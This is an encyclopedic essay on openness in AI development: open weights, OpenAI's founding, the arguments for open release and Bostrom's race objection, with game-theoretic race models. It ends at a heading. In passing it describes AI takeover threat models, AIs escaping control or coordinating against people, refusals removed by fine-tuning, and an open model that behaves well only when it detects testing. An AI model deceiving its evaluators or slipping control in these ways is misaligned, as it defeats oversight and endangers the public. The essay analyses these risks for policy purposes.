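# Openness in AI Research and Safety: Open Release, the Development Race and the Risk of a Rogue Actor Self-Improving First

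## What openness in AI means and why it became a safety question

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of making some part of AI development public. A developer can publish the science behind a system, its source code, the data it learned from, the trained system itself, its safety techniques, its capabilities, or the organisation's goals and plans. Supporters argue that openness spreads power over an important technology and lets outsiders find flaws. Critics, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue that it makes the race to build advanced AI closer, and that a careless or hostile developer could finish first by using everyone else's work. Both sides include people who work on AI safety.

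### What a developer can publish

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, its *weights*. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the program's outputs, using huge quantities of text or other data. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open model as of July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion weights. Most of the expense of a model comes from producing its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights has the trained model without paying to develop it.

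*Open-weight* models are those whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units the model processes), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. With these, a researcher can see the probability the model gives to every possible continuation of a text, while the user of a chat service sees only the finished answer. Anyone who downloads the model can also study its internal workings, run it on private data without an internet connection, or *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it, without the developer knowing.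 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill.

An outsider can learn little from a model's weights about how it was trained. To find out, they need the *training data* and the *training code*, the software that turned the data into weights. The data may also help explain why a model answers as it does, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Someone with the data, the code and enough computers can rebuild the model from scratch, or change the data or code and see what happens. Developers of open-weight models often release only the *inference code*, which runs a finished model but can't train one.

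Researchers also share *published methods*, mostly in papers. A competent reader can try a published idea on an entirely different model, but a paper provides much less than a working system. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) observed that results are hard to reproduce from a paper alone because they depend heavily on the exact settings and machines used. She therefore thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code.

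These differences matter for the argument about a race because weights give the recipient a capability that somebody else has already reached, while methods and training code help the recipient make the next, stronger model. Weights can help with that too, since a developer can build on an open model or train a new one to imitate its outputs. Still, someone worried about misuse this year will focus mostly on weights, and someone worried about who builds the first far-superhuman AI should focus at least as much on ideas.

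### Degrees of openness

Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". He noted that even the most open laboratory could go further, for instance by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings. Krakovna roughly distinguished technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board), and a developer can share one kind freely while withholding the other.

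Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to the model itself. The example in the last row, OLMo from the research institute Ai2, comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 |
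| Programming interface | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without ever holding it | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

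The first four rows are what people mean by a *closed* model. Journalists and companies often use "open source" too broadly, for everything below them. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without training code. Even the official standard is disputed, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, accepts detailed information about the training data in place of the data itself.

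DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are open in very different ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published R1's weights in January 2025 but withheld the training data. Anyone with the hardware can run R1 privately and retrain it to drop its refusals, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check what material shaped its answers or rebuild it. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights private but published a "system card", a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. Readers can learn what OpenAI looked for and found, but they have no copy of the model to check the findings against. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines will say R1 is more open, while a regulator who wants to know what dangers the developer tested for may well prefer GPT-5's system card.

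A developer that keeps a model's weights closed can release them later, but it can't undo a release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person will have kept one. This is why there is interest in *staged release*, in which a developer widens access step by step as evidence of a model's safety comes in, perhaps to auditors first and then to selected researchers. It is also why people ask about *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that explains how to pick locks adds almost no risk if every library has a book on it. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that many small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

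### How the question arose

In 2015 the leading laboratories shared much of what they learned. According to Bostrom, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Their employers also released free software platforms that anyone could use to build machine-learning systems, and staff and interns took ideas with them when they moved between companies. The companies were open partly to recruit able young researchers, who wanted to publish and build a reputation. Bostrom called the degree of openness high but not maximal; companies that worked on applications tended to be more secretive.

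OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Corporate laboratories shared much of their research, but commercial interests steered it, which worried the founders, according to Fortune (2015). In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Sam Altman, one of its two chairmen, went further in an interview, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

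*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied OpenAI's statement on the day of the announcement, when it expressed the wish that AI be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site ends at "as possible", leaving out "safely". The omission is important because critics doubted that AI could be distributed both broadly and safely.

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He granted that sharing makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. Otherwise, he argued, publication lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, because that person can always take the newest design and run it untested. Bill Hibbard (2016) replied the following March, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, that the first human-level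 AI would need large-scale computing resources. In August, Krakovna proposed a compromise, with separate decisions for separate kinds of information. Bostrom's paper, which was published in a journal in 2017, was to his knowledge the first academic work directly on the subject, and he called its conclusions tentative. OpenAI later became far more secretive, a change its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already defended in a message that Willison (2024) reproduces.

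### The terms of the dispute

Alexander and Bostrom were thinking about AI much stronger than anything that existed in 2015, and their arguments depend on a few special terms.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing research that produces better AI, which is then better at doing that research. Suppose a model discovers a cheaper way to train models, and its developer spends the savings on a stronger successor. The successor would then find the next improvement sooner.

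If each round of self-improvement is much shorter than the last, AI may go from roughly human-level to far superhuman within days to months, too quickly for rivals to catch up. This is called a *fast takeoff*. Alexander's example starts below human level, with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Self-improvement doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. New improvements might become harder to find as quickly as the AI gets better at finding them, in which case progress could continue at an ordinary pace for years.

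A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A company would have one if its AI could defeat the US military before the government had time to respond. The lead is measured by how long the next developer would need to match what the front-runner can do now. An eight-month lead might mean a better product and some extra revenue if progress is slow, but in a fast takeoff it might be enough to give the front-runner a decisive strategic advantage.

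Two more terms come from Bostrom's analysis. A *hardware overhang* exists when the world already has enough computing power for very advanced AI and lacks only an algorithmic idea, so a single clever paper could trigger its development. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to solve global coordination problems. A world federation with real authority and a global dictatorship would both be singletons, though Bostrom noted that many people could still shape the future under a singleton.

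He also divided the difficulty into two problems. The *control problem* is how to make AI do what its designers intend, which fails if the AI deceives them. The *political problem* is how to get the people who have AI to use it for the common good, which can fail even when the AI does as it is told, for example if it serves a military junta.

A *rogue actor* is a person, group or state that would build or use advanced AI without adequate safeguards, or in order to dominate others. The term does not cover an AI that acts against its operators, which many writers call "rogue AI". Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two problems as "malicious use" and "loss of control". A criminal who fine-tunes an open model to write malware is engaged in malicious use, because the criminal still controls the model, whereas loss of control means that nobody can steer the system.

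One event can involve both, and that was Alexander's main fear. In his essay, "Dr. Amoral" wishes nobody harm but skips safety testing to finish first, and the result is an AI that no one controls. Tse and colleagues, writing about actual models eleven years later, discuss misuse and accidents at length but leave loss of control off their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That is a fair reading of current models, but it doesn't settle much about the far more capable ones Alexander had in mind.

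### Who is open today, and what remains in dispute

As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to theirs and keep the weights private, but publish safety reports on the models. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts these models only several months behind the best closed ones. American companies also release some weights, and OpenAI did so in August 2025 for the first time since 2019. Fully open models, including their training data, remain rare.

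People who disagree about whether this is too much openness or too little mostly disagree about four things.

Bostrom reasoned that openness makes the AI race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. The leader then has a smaller lead, and so less time to stop and make a system safe. How much the lead shrinks is an empirical question.

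The risk of publishing AI research openly depends partly on whether ideas or computing power decide who builds self-improving AI first. If building it takes an enormous data centre, a rogue actor can download all the published research and still fail. If the necessary computing power is already available (a "hardware overhang"), one published idea might be enough for a rogue actor to succeed.

Open models help both attackers and defenders, and it is unclear which gain more. A criminal can use the weights to strip out the safeguards, while a company's security staff can use the same weights to search their own systems for security flaws without depending on an outside supplier.

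Outside access may improve safety research, some of which requires a model's weights. Although Bostrom worried about the development race, he thought outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because developers can presumably fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

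## The case for openness: no one should hold advanced AI alone

The main safety argument for openness is that giving everyone access to advanced AI could keep any one company or government from having AI far stronger than everyone else's. A company or government with that advantage could impose its will on others, and they could do little if it behaved badly or lost control of the system.

### OpenAI's founding argument

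Sam Altman and Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chairmen, made this argument to the journalist Steven Levy when they launched it. In the extract reprinted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk distinguished people who want many AIs from people who want a small number, and added, "We think probably many is good." He hoped each person's AI would feel like an extension of themselves, as email and phone apps already do, and contrasted this with one "large central intelligence". In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, because then no small set of individuals could have "AI superpower".

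Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil too. In the reply that Slate Star Codex reproduces, Altman said that decent people far outnumber the Dr. Evils and together "can contain the bad elements". He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried much more about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it, there would be "nothing to counteract it".

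Altman was claiming both that nobody can dominate a world in which everyone has AI and that the well-meaning majority will be able to stop everyone else from doing serious damage. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because many people who could not dominate the world might still be able to do it serious damage.

### What supporters argue now

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, worries less about a superhuman machine than about who supplies ordinary AI assistants. In a speech to the United Nations Open Source Week in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said he expects people to get nearly all their information through these assistants. He said every AI system is biased, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all the assistants, their biases will affect what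 everyone learns. He argued that people need many different assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press".

Most countries can't afford to build a leading model, so LeCun thinks the only solution is a shared open platform that each country can adapt. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed. LeCun is trying to build such a platform through his Project Tapestry. Partners around the world would jointly train a single model, keeping their data local and exchanging only numbers derived from it. They would then fine-tune the model for their own populations.

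Elizabeth Seger studies open models at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, she thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing mass concentration of power. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) counted decentralised control among the benefits of open release, but argued that some highly capable models of the near future might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

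Expertise in AI can become concentrated, just as models can. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, a company that has released two open-weight models, warns that without strong open models, the skills of training and deploying AI could end up in a few laboratories. Everyone else would be "less able to understand, adapt, or govern the technology". A government whose engineers have only used AI through someone else's service may struggle to regulate that service, let alone replace it.

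Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, wants the United States to develop more open models. In July 2026 he used his first post on X to promote an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". If most of a country's hospitals use one company's model, a breach or a hidden fault affects all of them at once. The signatories also argued that competition between many developers keeps the gains from AI widely shared. They admitted that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but thought a ban would be the wrong response. Huang wrote that the world needs leading models that are open and leading models that are closed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

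### Who profits

Huang's position is also good for Nvidia. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the fully open OLMo models, sorted the motives for supporting open models into capitalism, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom. Under capitalism, he mentioned that big companies like to lower the price of whatever their customers buy alongside their own product. If models are free, customers have more to spend on chips. Tom's Hardware adds that open models often run in companies' own data centres and on regional clouds, whose owners have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's.

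None of the letter's first 25 signatories sold a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which both do, had signed by 27 July, at most three days later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). That left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

Critics accuse the closed side of self-interest as well. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted by CSET, charged that companies that would rather not compete with open source are telling policymakers AI is so dangerous that large models should need a licence. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said the list of companies that hadn't signed the letter was far more interesting than the list of those that had, according to The Next Web. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a statement on its website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called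 open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Almost everyone prominent in this dispute would make money from the policy they recommend. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

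### The argument in four steps

The full case for openness as a safety measure needs four premises:

1. Concentrated control of advanced AI is a grave danger.
2. Open release spreads the capability to more people.
3. Many AIs of comparable strength restrain one another.
4. People who misuse their access do less harm than concentrated control would have done.

Not every supporter relies on all of them. Altman's answer about Dr. Evil depends completely on AIs restraining each other. LeCun's case barely does, because he compares AIs to newspapers, and a country benefits from having many newspapers even if they never restrain each other.

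### How bad is concentrated control?

In a Slate Star Codex post responding to OpenAI, Scott Alexander said he couldn't work out what future its founders were trying to prevent. He argued that if AI improves slowly, a company that dominates it will resemble Microsoft in the 1990s, and the government can break it up or regulate it. He thought a company could overpower the government only in a fast takeoff, and that in that case it would be foolish to give the research to a malicious developer, whom he called "Dr. Evil". He didn't want Google's Larry Page to rule the world, but he thought human extinction would be far worse.

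Alexander's argument assumes a government that is separate from the monopolist and wants to restrain it, so the argument fails if the monopolist is a government. Amodei says his main fear is that an authoritarian state will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. But he would prevent this by restricting chips, and he considers the openness of the state's models irrelevant. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned in August 2026 about a select few, including governments, controlling advanced AI, according to Fortune (2026).

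Power can also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that an institution controlling access to the most advanced technology can begin to see itself as the technology's governor. Its leaders may be thoughtful, but nobody elected them. This is less harmful than a dictatorship, but much easier to imagine happening in the next few years.

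Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that one developer will become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and more likely that many people's preferences will shape the future. But he makes an important exception for a hardware overhang, in which openness would make it more likely that a small group takes everything, because the group could add the last missing idea to published research.

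### Would many AIs restrain one another?

Altman assumed that people would control their AIs and that most of those people would be decent. A more ambitious version of his argument is that if one of many comparable AIs escapes control, the others can contain it. Bostrom called this reasoning "quite problematic" as an argument for openness.

Several AIs can compete fiercely without any of them serving people. Bostrom compared humans in this position to the other hominid species that once lived alongside *Homo sapiens*. Many modern humans competed with each other, but this did little to help the other species survive.

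The AIs might also all fail in the same way. Bostrom noted that laboratories that share code and algorithms are more likely to build near-copies of one design, with the same flaw in their controls. If ten thousand organisations fine-tuned an open model that behaves well only when it detects that someone is testing it, none of them would have a sound system to restrain the rest. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger described a more ordinary form of the problem, in which a vulnerability in a popular base model ends up in every product that developers build on it. LeCun's Project Tapestry has the same weakness, because its many national assistants would all descend from one model. Fine-tuning could give them different languages and political opinions without fixing a deeper fault.

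A balance might not last, either. Automated systems can interact in ways that none of their designers intended, as simple trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Advanced AIs could plan, and they might coordinate with each other better than people can. Bostrom doubted that anyone could be confident such a balance would hold, even if it protected people at first.

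If having several AIs helps, a single developer could build them all and make sure they were evenly matched. Bostrom conceded that one developer's AIs would probably resemble each other more than AIs from separate developers would. But openness also makes separate developers' AIs more alike, and he couldn't tell whether it would increase or reduce variety overall.

He then worked out what a defender would have to assume for the argument to work. The first assumption is that AIs of the same design are safe as long as they have different goals. Openness would then help, because separate developers naturally give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer loses out by building an AI that works for somebody else. The second is that no AI can seize control, alone or with allies. The AIs would then have to compete for customers and investors by offering people good terms, much as companies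 do now.

Companies offer good terms partly because courts and police stop them from simply taking what they want. Bostrom therefore asked what the state would do in this model. If it were powerful enough to regulate the AIs and enforce the law, people might do well. Without such a state, he suggested, the situation might be more like seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as little principalities hoping to join the winning coalition.

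To overrule any coalition of AIs, a strong state would need either more capable AI than theirs or control over the computers they run on. Either would give the state a great deal of concentrated power, which is a problem for supporters of openness. They can reply that elections and courts make a democratic state a safer holder of such power than a company, which is plausible for some states. But much of the safety would then come from those institutions, and openness would help mainly by stopping a private rival from becoming more powerful than they are.

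Defenders of openness have a stronger argument if they keep to Altman's original comparison with a single dominant AI. A flaw shared by many AIs is no worse than the same flaw in the only AI, and a balance that lasts ten years is better than none. This is a good reply if the AIs would be equally well made in both cases, but it fails if a single developer with a comfortable lead would use the time to find and fix the flaw.

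Even if AIs obey their owners and most owners are decent, they may be unable to contain a harmful minority. Bostrom imagined a cheap engineered microorganism against which defence remains prohibitively expensive. If thousands of independent actors could make it, one of them would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, and the good intentions of the others wouldn't help much. He thought a singleton might be safer for this reason. He also worried about the AIs themselves, in case they can suffer. Competing owners would have an incentive to keep copying digital workers until another copy earned only its running costs. Without global coordination, nobody could prevent this, because the work could move to wherever the laws were weakest.

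### How much power does a download give?

Open release has widened the field of developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covered 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, between June 2020 and August 2025. The dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI in open-weight AI declined sharply over that period. But download counts don't measure how much power people gained by downloading the models.

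People who download an open model still need computers to run it. Many open models run on a laptop, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, but the strongest don't. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has. A university could rent enough machines to run the model. But if it can run ten copies and a cloud company can run a million, having the same weights hardly makes them equals, especially in work that can be split among many copies, such as research or hacking.

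Bostrom expected computing power to matter more once everyone had the same algorithms. He saw this as an advantage because computing power was fairly widely distributed, money could buy it, and governments could control it to some extent. Influence over AI would therefore roughly follow existing wealth and political power, rather than going to whichever laboratory made a breakthrough. That makes a surprise monopoly less likely, but countries with little wealth or power, such as Sierra Leone, would still have little influence. Computing power also looks less evenly distributed than he suggested. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity.

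Open models can also leave users dependent on the developer, and Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, warns that middle powers relying on DeepSeek's or Meta's may face this problem. A country can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but it gets the next model only if the developer releases it. Ukraine is less worried about this dependence. In a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report, the country says it built its national language model on Gemma, Google's open-weight model, because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer", which it prefers to renting a system it can't inspect. The terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed Google to restrict its use remotely, according to Lambert, though Google released Gemma 4 under a standard permissive licence.

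The history of software also suggests that openness may not prevent a few companies from dominating AI. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that a few companies came to dominate the technology sector while open-source software was widely embraced. A company can also gain from giving a model away. As Seger explained on Hear This Idea, outsiders find the model's flaws and improve it for free, and engineers learn the company's tools before it hires them.

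Some supporters accept that releasing weights isn't enough. The signatories of Nvidia's letter also asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and Konwinski wants a research commons with its own resources.

Openness therefore protects against some kinds of concentration better than others. It lets a newspaper or a small country with modest computers keep a decent model that no company can switch off, which answers much of LeCun's worry about a few companies filtering the world's information. Openness offers much less protection against someone who has a thousand times the computing power and wants to take over.

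### Misuse against monopoly

The case for openness also depends on it preventing more harm than it causes, and LeCun thinks it easily does. In the speech Belshaw transcribed, he called the dangers of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons "very widely overstated" and compared restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also has no concerns about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The comparison with printing is weaker for an AI that can carry out an attack itself than for one that only provides information. LeCun also considers today's language models clever only in coding and mathematics, and thinks AI can barely improve itself in other fields, but those two fields make up much of AI research.

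Alexander reached the opposite conclusion largely because he counted extinction among the possible results of openness. If the worst result of openness is ten times as bad as the worst result of monopoly, openness is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of monopoly by more than ten percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of catastrophe. LeCun believes openness adds almost nothing to the chance of catastrophe, so in his view even a small reduction in the chance of monopoly is worth having.

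Other supporters are less confident than LeCun. Thinking Machines Lab considers the effect on security uncertain and rejects indiscriminate release. Lambert reconsidered the risk of hacking in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a wave of critical software flaws came to light that October. Seger told Hear This Idea that open release is a net benefit in the vast majority of cases. She said nearly everyone at the workshops she attended agreed that a model might one day be too dangerous for the public to download, but they couldn't agree on when, or on how capable it would have to be.

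## Bostrom's objection: openness tightens the race and removes the chance to pause

Bostrom's main objection, first circulated in a 2016 technical report, is that openness brings competitors closer to the leading developer in the last stage before somebody builds the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). The leader may need to pause during this short period to make its system safe, and it can only do so if nobody else is about to finish.

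Speed is a minor part of Bostrom's objection. He thought that openness might make AI arrive sooner, but that a bit more openness would change the pace only modestly. Faster progress could also either raise or lower the overall risk. It leaves less time for safety research, and extra openness helps that research less than other AI work, because safety researchers probably share most of their results anyway. But an earlier superintelligence might protect people sooner from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

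Bostrom wrote that, from a near-term perspective, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". But he was concerned that openness would leave the leader without the slack to pause at the end of the race.

### How a lead pays for safety

Suppose one company discovers a much better way to train AI, and this puts it a year ahead of a rival with just as many computers. If the company publishes its method, it loses most of that lead, and more developers end up close to the front.

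The leader may need that time because some safety work might have to wait until the rest of the AI is fully functional. Bostrom asked readers to imagine a control method that takes six more months to design, build and test after that point. A developer with a one-year lead could do this work and still finish six months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would finish four months after a rival that skipped the work. Its caution would then change who launches the first superintelligence without making the launch safer.

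Making an AI safe might also make it perform worse. In another of Bostrom's examples, the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could tolerate this until someone found a control method that didn't slow the AI down. If the slowdown were permanent, the developer might still have time to arrange a global agreement never to launch the faster, more dangerous version. In a close race, the developer would fall behind as soon as a rival launched the unsafe version.

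How much this matters depends on how much of the safety work has to wait until the end. If researchers can solve the control problem in advance, using weaker systems, the leader will need very little time then and a close race will do less damage. Bostrom left open whether they can, and wrote only that the ability to pause may be crucial if some necessary part of the control method can't be developed earlier.

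A lead makes it possible to pause, but some leaders will press on anyway. Fear of a German bomb was one reason the United States put speed ahead of safety in developing the atomic bomb. But in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

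### One careless developer is enough

Bostrom expected that a large enough pool of competitors would contain at least one team willing to build superintelligence without adequate safeguards. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of going ahead without them. The chance that all *n* developers hold back is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 14% for three developers and 64% for twenty. To bring the figure for twenty developers down to 14%, each developer's chance of going ahead would have to be below 0.8%.

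The calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, but their decisions wouldn't be quite independent. They read the same research and some answer to the same governments, so a frightening test result might make them all stop together. In the extreme case, where either everyone goes ahead or nobody does, the chance stays at 5% however many developers there are. But competition could also make each developer more reckless. If having twenty developers instead of three raised each one's chance from 5% to 10%, the total would rise to 88%. The formula also assumes that every developer could finish, and some of the twenty might not.

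### A model of the race

Bostrom had already helped model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

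A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This formula expresses Bostrom's argument that a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3. The second team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions, so the leader falls behind if its safety level goes above 0.3. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%.

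The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 4. At that value, dropping every precaution gives the same advantage as a quarter of the full range of capability.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
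| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In the right-hand column, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer together. The average lead is 1.33 with two teams and 0.67 with five. However, the danger falls slightly with five teams when each team knows only its own capability and enmity is moderate. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

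More surprisingly, knowledge adds to the danger. A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, so it mostly doesn't. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners, but this only matters if all of them are weak, because otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. Once they also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams that are closely matched will cut corners too, and this happens much more often than every team being weak. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

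Armstrong and colleagues did not model the publication of algorithms, but sharing algorithms should bring the teams' capabilities closer. In the right-hand column, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two teams. Halving the range of capabilities raises the risk for five hostile teams from 45% to 67%. Nobody knows the true range or level of enmity for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show whether each change raises or lowers the risk.

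### What if the leader can lose?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues rebuilt the model for two states and added a number, *m*, for how *decisive* the race is. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)].

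When *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its lead. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the same as the older one.

This change can reverse the finding about knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, it was more dangerous for the states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was below that.

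Knowing a rival's position can either reduce or intensify competition. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to win. States that discover they are close cut corners on safety. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners improves the chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals stop doing it. Weak states that can't see their rivals' positions are slower to stop.

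They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone what the Soviets could do, and the Americans, who were close behind, hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. These examples make the logic easier to follow, but they are weak evidence for it, because the model came first and other examples could probably have been found that fit it less well.

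The newer model weakens one of Bostrom's minor points. In an endnote, he cited *Racing to the Precipice* as a reason to think that openness about capabilities might worsen the race even if it helped nobody build anything. That now looks true only of decisive races. The newer model affects his main argument less, because that argument is about the final stage, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive near the end as researchers learn what works. They also found that when states know each other's capabilities and luck plays almost no part, a smaller gap means less safety, as in the older model.

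In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. They also considered a version in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and takes fewer precautions, so the overall risk rises. This is bad news for open development, because a world in which many developers run near-frontier systems looks more like the second version.

### Hostility matters as much as the lead

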